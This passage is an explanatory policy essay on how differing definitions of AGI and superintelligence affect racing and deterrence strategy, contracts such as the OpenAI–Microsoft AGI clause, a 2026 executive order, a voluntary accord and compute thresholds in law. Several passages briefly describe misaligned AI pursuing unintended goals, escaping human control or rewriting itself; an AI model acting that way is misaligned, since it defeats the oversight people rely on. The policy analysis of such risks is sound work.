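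The case for racing depends on AGI leading to an intelligence explosion. If AGI means a capable remote worker, a six-month lead brings six months of cheaper office work, and a country that builds AGI second but adopts it faster could still end up richer.

Racing also makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds. Many who signed the Statement on Superintelligence would agree with Trump that superintelligence would be decisive. But they think nobody yet knows how to control it, in which case the country that builds it first may not gain anything.

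*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises by the research organization RAND in which participants responded to a simulated national crisis caused by advanced AI. Their recommendations depended on how they defined AGI, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts who met to discuss the global risks of AGI thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to watch for AI that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. By these criteria, an AI that plans submarine warfare brilliantly gives a general a strategic advantage, even if it fails at simple tasks like booking a flight. The experts also warned against treating competition with China as a simple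 race.

### Deterring a rival

A country that fears losing the race could also threaten to stop the winner. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the psychometric definition of AGI, set out this strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power can tolerate a rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence. The rival could succeed and gain power over everyone else, or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. As long as every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

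Deterrence works only if both sides can recognize the forbidden act. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but from outside, a training run for superintelligence may look the same as one for the next commercial chatbot. A government that waits until superintelligence exists will act too late, but if it acts at the first sign of AGI, it might have to treat ordinary commercial data centers as military targets, since Brockman and Huang have already announced that AGI is here. A foreign analyst who reads about a large federal budget for "Super Intelligence" also has to work out whether it funds an attempt at world domination or routine software such as spam filters.

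*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger comes from the race or from the ambiguous period before AGI. The ambiguous period seems worse for deterrence, because two governments with different definitions of AGI could each believe they were behaving reasonably. One could see a bid for supremacy in what the other considered an improvement to its office software.

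If superintelligence gave no decisive advantage, the threats would be a mistake, because governments would be risking war to stop something no more dangerous than a rival's better factories.

### Preparing without a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, recommend resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, keeping offline copies of its records makes a hospital more resilient against cyberattacks, whether the attacker is an amateur or a large group of AI agents. They also want AI to spread through the economy.

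In a joint statement in Asterisk, they and the *AI 2027* group support this up to a point. They think wider use helps people learn about AI's weaknesses and lets defenders use it against attacks such as hacking. They also agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning it may pursue goals its makers didn't intend, so nobody should let today's AI control nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions on its own.

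This strategy doesn't require anyone to recognize AGI when it arrives, but it works only up to a certain level of AI capability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. The *AI 2027* group expects most safeguards other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Backups, for example, help much less when the attacker never gives up and is cleverer than the people restoring the files.

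The threshold matters even more for spreading adoption. If AI stays near the human level, adoption makes society safer, because every hospital that uses AI discovers errors that others can avoid. But if superintelligence is coming soon, adoption makes society more vulnerable. People lose an advantage over AI with each power station or chip factory they let it run, and the AI gets closer to being able to survive without them.

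*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to national security. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, learn to counter enemy weapons that use AI, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the AI race or restrict its pace. This strategy doesn't depend on predicting when AGI will arrive. But it assumes that the United States can get through the disruption and that American officials will still have options afterwards. Someone who expects people to lose control permanently would rather prevent the disruption.

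### Which measures need a belief in superintelligence?

In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz argues that the definition matters less for policy than all this suggests. He thinks a belief in AGI is enough to support most of the measures under serious discussion in August 2026, because they would do a lot of good with little downside. His examples include transparency, auditing, safety tests of models that companies use internally, enforcement of export controls, and groundwork for slowing down later. He thinks only measures with serious downsides, such as a full international pause, require a belief in superintelligence.

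The logic is easier to see with numbers. A measure is worth its cost if:

chance of the disaster × loss it would prevent > cost of the measure

Suppose that auditing every frontier model costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage. The audits are worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 0.5% a year. A pause that costs $1 trillion a year would not be worthwhile even if the attack were certain. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to prevent a much larger loss, and the usual reason for expecting such a loss is superintelligence.

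The table applies this test to the main measures, including two that Mowshowitz does not list, security and adoption.

| Measure | Weakest belief that supports it | What still depends on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Today's AI can do harm | Whether companies must report on internal models as well as products |
| Independent audits | Today's AI can do harm | Whether a failed audit can stop a training run |
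| Security against theft | Thieves could misuse today's AI | Whether to guard against criminals or against the best foreign spies |
| Export controls on chips | AGI may come soon, and a lead would matter | How much a few months' lead is worth |
| Spreading adoption | Today's AI is useful | Whether adoption makes society safer or gives away control |
| Preparing to slow down | AGI may come soon | Which ability should trigger the slowdown |
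| International pause | AI could cause a catastrophe that outweighs the huge cost | How long it must last and which systems it must cover |

On transparency and audits, Mowshowitz is too cautious, because people can support these measures without believing in AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI soon, but in the Asterisk statement they support disclosure of safety measures, independent audits during and after training, and better protection for whistleblowers.

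The agreement weakens once an audit has consequences. Mowshowitz himself worries that audits will have no "teeth" and that a company could game a risk report. An audit with serious consequences might stop a training run worth billions of dollars, which amounts to a pause for one company. People who worry about fraud and hacking might accept a fine for a failed audit, but they would need to fear something worse before they let an auditor shut down the project.

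Security is similar. Every AI company has a reason to protect its models from theft, because a thief could use them for cyberattacks. Keeping out the best intelligence services is much more expensive, and it slows research by restricting who can see what. That level of security makes sense mainly for a company that expects its next model to be decisive.

Export controls fit Mowshowitz's claim less well, because people who expect more powerful AI don't always support them more strongly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss the controls in the joint statement, but their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues against trying to keep AI in a few hands, partly because that creates single points of failure. If AI spreads like electricity, a ban on chip sales costs the seller money and delays a rival by a few months that may hardly matter. People who expect AGI to bring military advantages have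 a better reason to support the controls, and Amodei wants to keep them while negotiating with China. But a believer in superintelligence who wants a joint pause might prefer to trade chips for the right to inspect Chinese data centers.

Supporting preparations for a slowdown requires much weaker beliefs than supporting the slowdown itself. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown. A signatory only has to think that people might one day want to use those tools. By September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the companies to immediately agree on a framework for pacing, and to work together until safety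 research had overtaken the race for capability.

Mowshowitz's claim is both most useful and least exact when applied to a pause. Even supporters of an international halt admit that it would give up valuable uses of AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and the financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Inspections could also leak secrets. Few people would accept all this to prevent ordinary job losses.

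But an AI far below superintelligence might also cause a disaster that could outweigh such costs, for example by helping someone design a virus. If a pandemic would cost $20 trillion and a pause reduced the yearly chance of one by ten percentage points, the pause would save $2 trillion a year on average, twice the cost in the earlier example. Someone who completely rejected the idea of superintelligence could support a pause on those grounds.

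Expecting superintelligence isn't enough to make someone support a pause, either. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses" but opposes a pause, because he thinks that companies can build such AI safely and that an authoritarian state might otherwise build it first. To support a pause, a person also has to believe that superintelligence is coming soon, that the safety problem will take longer to solve, and that other countries will comply with an agreement to pause. Lifland believes the first two and thinks an agreement is worth trying.

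### What rivals can agree on without a definition

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, RAND, 2026) looks for goals that people could share despite these disagreements. It argues that humanity will get the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives while living alongside AI, and if the world's competing powers have a security system stable enough to give them time to arrange this. The two conditions depend on each other. For example, a country that fears an attack next month won't spend years working out how its citizens should live with AI.

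*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026), a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, emphasizes preserving options. The United States and China disagree about a lot, but both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". Neither has to decide whether AGI or superintelligence would cause such a future. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd similarly expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armies whether or not any company crosses a threshold that may be impossible to identify.

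This is more useful than arguing about words, but it is so general that nearly everyone can agree with it. Supporters of racing will say that winning preserves America's options, and supporters of a pause will say that pausing does. The term "meaningful control" is also about as vague as "general intelligence".

In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds in his November essay. Officials need to agree on what counts as an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign power company, but they can do that even if they disagree completely about AGI. The hotline is also easy to abandon if it proves useless, whereas the bombing of a data center or the escape of a superintelligence would be much harder to undo.

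### Should animal charities plan for AI and factory farms?

The same problem comes up in plans outside AI policy. Some animal charities expect AI to speed up research on cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter. But they expect the farm lobby to keep pushing for laws against selling it, so they conclude that the movement will still need skilled campaigners and policy experts when transformative AI arrives.

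Critics within the movement reply that only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows down, because it reaches a limit or because people decide to stop it, and ordinary campaigns still make sense. In the other, superintelligent AI changes the world so radically that nobody can assume there will still be factory farms, or even laws and lobbies like today's. The critics think charities are planning for an impossible future in which AI transforms science but leaves politics unchanged, since an AI that can do scientists' work can also do campaigners' work. They would rather study how advanced AI might treat animals, or campaign for a pause.

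The critics are right that a system with general intelligence wouldn't stay in the laboratory. The best objection is that "transformative AI" doesn't have to mean such a system. Karnofsky's definition requires only a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution gave people farm animals, and the machines and cheap energy of the industrial revolution later made factory farming possible. The two fusion programs described earlier would be transformative in this sense. They would also make chicken sheds cheaper to heat, but neither could write campaign material. The middle future is therefore possible if transformative AI is defined by its effects. The critics can exclude it only by assuming that transformative AI means superintelligence, or something that soon leads to it.

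Even superintelligence might not close the farms. Some people may want meat from a real animal however cheap the alternative is, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might supply that meat very efficiently.

Another objection is that the critics' argument changes little in practice, because research on a future as strange as they expect may not produce much that a charity can act on. The critics accept part of this, and don't oppose traditional campaigns as preparation for a world in which AI comes late or is too unpredictable to plan for.

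A charity that isn't sure which future to expect can discount the value of its plans instead of abandoning them. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will make its work irrelevant before 2029 and a 40% chance that it will do so before 2036. A project that pays off in 2029 keeps 90% of its expected value, while one that pays off in 2036 keeps only 60%. Getting hens out of cages soon would then look better than training lobbyists for a fight over cultivated meat in ten years.

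## What happens when contracts and laws use the terms?

A charity can allow for several meanings of "transformative AI" by discounting its plans, but a judge enforcing a contract needs to know whether a particular event has happened. For years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, because Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights once it did. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

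### The AGI clause

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement back to Microsoft's first investment in 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. This suited OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, because OpenAI could decide how to share AGI if its investors had no commercial rights to it.

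The charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which was too vague to settle such an expensive dispute. The 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly contained a financial test instead. According to documents described by The Information, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors could claim.

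This is a strange definition of intelligence. The two fusion programs described earlier might pass the test, although neither can read a letter. The AGI that can do every intellectual task but costs $10,000 an hour would fail it. An excellent AI might also fail if three rivals sold equally good systems, because competition would lower prices and customers would keep most of the benefit.

The test makes more sense as protection for investors, because it stopped OpenAI from cutting them off before its technology could repay them. But as reported, it required only the ability to make the profits, so OpenAI could have lost money every year and still presented a forecast of $100 billion, which Microsoft could have disputed.

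Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune. Microsoft could lose rights under their contract once OpenAI made that decision, and it reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Even without a declaration, the possibility of one gave OpenAI leverage whenever the two companies negotiated.

That October, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel agreed, OpenAI's revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft would end, and so would Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. But it would keep its license to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

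OpenAI still had a reason to want an early verdict that AGI had been reached. If it owed Microsoft $5 billion a year, for example, a verdict in 2027 instead of 2030 would save it $15 billion. Microsoft had the opposite incentive. The panel prevented either company from judging its own case, but it could not make it clearer what counts as AGI. The strongest models of late 2026 meet one definition of AGI and fail several others, so whoever chose the panel's definition would largely have decided who got the money. Extending Microsoft's license to 2032 probably reduced the conflict more than the panel did, because it left Microsoft with less to lose.

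The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to keep its models within limits on computing power. The companies set those limits well above what leading models needed at the time. Computing power is much easier to measure than general intelligence, which is why several laws also rely on it.

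The panel never had to make a decision. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that their definition of AGI and the procedure were unchanged, but on April 27 they announced new terms that did not depend on AGI.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Until 2032 | Until 2032 |
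| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |

Microsoft (2026) says the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, says Microsoft no longer has to fear that a symbolic announcement will undo years of investment. It adds that OpenAI can sell its products through Microsoft's competitors, such as Amazon and Google, which should help it prepare to sell shares to the public.

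OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, therefore didn't affect the contract when he welcomed the "AGI era" in September. He said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Under the October terms, people would have suspected him of trying to stop the payments. He still had a model to sell, though, and Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks. Of OpenAI's tests, GDPval is the closest to the charter's definition of AGI.

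A date is much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI, but it won't end Microsoft's rights when OpenAI builds AGI, as the 2019 clause was apparently meant to do. If OpenAI builds an AI in 2028 that can do everybody's job, Microsoft will still have a license to it until 2032.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI also made a public commitment that depends on AGI. OpenAI warns in its 2018 charter that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

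It is unclear whether this promise still stands. In April, Sam Altman published principles that don't repeat it, and on that basis Euronews (2026) reported the same month that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise in June. According to The Decoder, Altman accepts in the newer principles that OpenAI may at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the promise to step aside, because OpenAI could cooperate in this way and still compete.

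Suppose OpenAI still means to keep the promise and a rival with a good safety record is slightly ahead. If AGI means AI that beats the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the trigger may be close, since Lifland and colleagues put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If AGI has to do most paid work, including plumbing and care work, the rival is probably much further from it, and OpenAI can go on competing.

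A very lenient definition of AGI would release OpenAI from the promise, just as a very strict one would. Brockman personally believes that the company has already reached AGI, and if he is right, no rival can get there first. OpenAI would also decide whether the rival was "value-aligned", and the charter provides for no panel to check its decision.

The promise would be easier to keep if it named something outsiders could observe. For example, OpenAI could promise to offer its computing power to a rival if an evaluator such as METR found that the rival's AI was choosing and running most of its own research. People could still dispute the finding, but OpenAI could not avoid the promise by changing what it meant by AGI.

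### What "Super Intelligence" means in Washington

The US government's new term creates a different problem, because its clear legal meaning has little to do with the ordinary one. Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and temporarily gives the term the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The order does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to the full text published by Hindustan Times.

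The order changes very little for most companies. It puts no duties on private parties and contains no penalties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Companies that deal with the government have a small practical problem, because the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, while the statutes still use them. A company bidding for a federal contract might therefore have to offer "super intelligence" while citing a law on "artificial intelligence".

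Trump has gone further than the order. On October 8 he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal process that includes a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could also challenge it as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. If the rule survived, an investor who read that a company "develops super intelligence" could not tell whether it was trying to build AI that outperforms all of humanity or was making ordinary software such as spam filters.

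The part of the order most likely to matter required the president's science adviser to propose, within 60 days (by November 28), a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider. The order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and the White House apparently hadn't published it a week after the deadline.

The proposal could differ a lot from the temporary definition, because it has to reflect the abilities praised in the order's opening section. That section is about frontier systems that help people do what was previously impossible in science and medicine. A simple program that scores applications for disability benefits doesn't do that. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with a narrower term throughout federal law, a rule requiring agencies to check their AI for errors might no longer protect an applicant whom the program wrongly rejected.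 A broader definition could extend old rules to ordinary software.

Only Congress can make such a change. Mondaq also warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards, so a company might have to track several vocabularies for the same product. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

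### An accord that doesn't need the word

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Despite the title, its commitments don't depend on anyone recognizing superintelligence. They apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", and they cover four layers of checks:

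- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

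The accord's weakness is enforcement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. There is no common auditor or standard way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass very different audits. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the signatories promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and that the oversight committee should meet by January 31, 2027.

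Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter say regulators could pursue a listed company for misleading investors if it publicly promised these checks and didn't carry them out. Customers could also write the checks into their contracts, and courts might come to expect them of any reasonably careful AI company, including one that never signed. Cooperating also carries a legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

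### What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed prohibiting superintelligence. Anyone who drafts such a law can't easily avoid the term, because they have to decide which systems the ban covers.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work by itself for long periods in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and could change itself in ways that escape human control. A system also counts if somebody could easily modify it to have all three abilities.

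Researchers usually use "AGI" for an AI that matches people at most tasks. The bill's definition therefore requires less intelligence than Bostrom's, but it adds requirements about independence and control. The bill would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them. The department would also study how to prevent or manage superintelligence, but the bill itself would not ban it.

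Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence law against developing or using superintelligence. The table shows what the law would prohibit under the order's temporary meaning, the Hawley and Blumenthal definition, and Bostrom's definition, which requires AI to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains.

| System | Order's meaning | Hawley and Blumenthal | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
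| The theorem-prover, which can't run a shop alone | Illegal | Legal, unless it is easy to fix | Legal |
| AI that matches people at most tasks, works alone for months and could escape control | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| AI far better than any expert at everything, but which only answers questions | Illegal | Legal, unless it is easy to make independent | Illegal |
| The same AI, working alone and able to escape control | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |

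Under the order's definition, the law would shut down hospital software that looks for tumors, the route planner in a delivery van and the government's own chatbot on America.gov. Nobody is proposing this. The order's definition applies only to the order itself, and Congress can define the word differently in any law it passes. But if Congress made "Super Intelligence" the official term for all AI, and legislators later banned superintelligence but forgot to define it, companies and courts would have to guess which meaning they intended.

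A ban using Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would prohibit some systems that a ban using Bostrom's would allow, and vice versa. A legislator who mainly fears losing control of AI should prefer the senators' definition, since a highly intelligent system that only answers questions is easier to switch off than a less intelligent one that rewrites itself. Bostrom's is better for a legislator who fears that the owner of the most intelligent machine will dominate everyone else, because the owner could use the machine's answers to do so.

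The senators' rule about systems that are easy to modify closes the loophole in which customers make an approved model more autonomous by adding software. But a developer would then have to predict what customers might add to its model before it knew whether the model was legal.

### Counting operations instead of judging intelligence

Most of the laws already in force avoid these problems by using a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go with dangerous abilities. The most common proxy is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

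A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the European threshold and roughly a third of California's. Later training adds to the total, but an engineer can still calculate it in an afternoon. No comparable calculation shows whether the finished model will match a well-educated adult.

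The drawback of this certainty is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only a tenth as many in a little over two years. By then, a new model could be as dangerous as one that California's law covers in 2026 and still fall below the law's threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's skill at a fraction of the cost.

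Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more ordinary models above the threshold. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, very few models had been trained with 10²⁵ operations, so the European threshold picked out the most advanced systems. A fixed number can therefore become too strict for harmless models while being too lenient for dangerous ones. European officials can change their threshold, apply the rules to a model below it, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it is safe. This makes the law more accurate, but somebody still has to judge the model's abilities.

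The number of operations used to train a model also doesn't reflect what happens after training. Running a million copies of an AGI may produce something that outperforms a whole research field, but it doesn't increase the number of training operations.

These laws don't completely avoid the question of generality either. A model that only forecasts the weather might use 10²⁶ operations, but testing whether it can design viruses would be pointless. The European rules therefore cover only models with "significant generality", and California's cover models that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. These criteria are vague, but there is rarely any doubt about whether they cover the chatbots and agents that the laws are mainly about.

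California also sets a revenue threshold. A developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Revenue is easy to check, and the threshold spares small companies a cost they might struggle to pay. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company could raise billions from investors and work only on superintelligence, yet have no revenue until it succeeded.

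The third approach is to describe the harm. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly one in which a frontier model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This approach is closest to what legislators care about, and it applies equally to a system with uneven abilities and to one as general as a person. It is also the hardest to apply in advance, because a developer has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and two honest engineers' estimates for the same model could differ by a factor of a hundred.

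How accurate a law's threshold must be depends on what the law requires. If a testing threshold wrongly includes a harmless $100 million model, its developer might spend another $1 million on testing and paperwork. If a ban used the same threshold, society would lose everything people could have done with the model. Computing power is therefore a reasonable way to decide who has to test a model, but a poor way to decide which models are illegal. Hawley and Blumenthal sensibly apply their testing requirement to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so nobody has to settle whether a system is superintelligent before examining it.

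Congress may soon try to regulate the process that could lead to superintelligence. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is revising her bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This would cover an important danger that a limit on training operations can miss. But the law would also need to define "little". If it considered only whether a person had approved each change, a company could get around it by automating everything else and having one employee approve every change.
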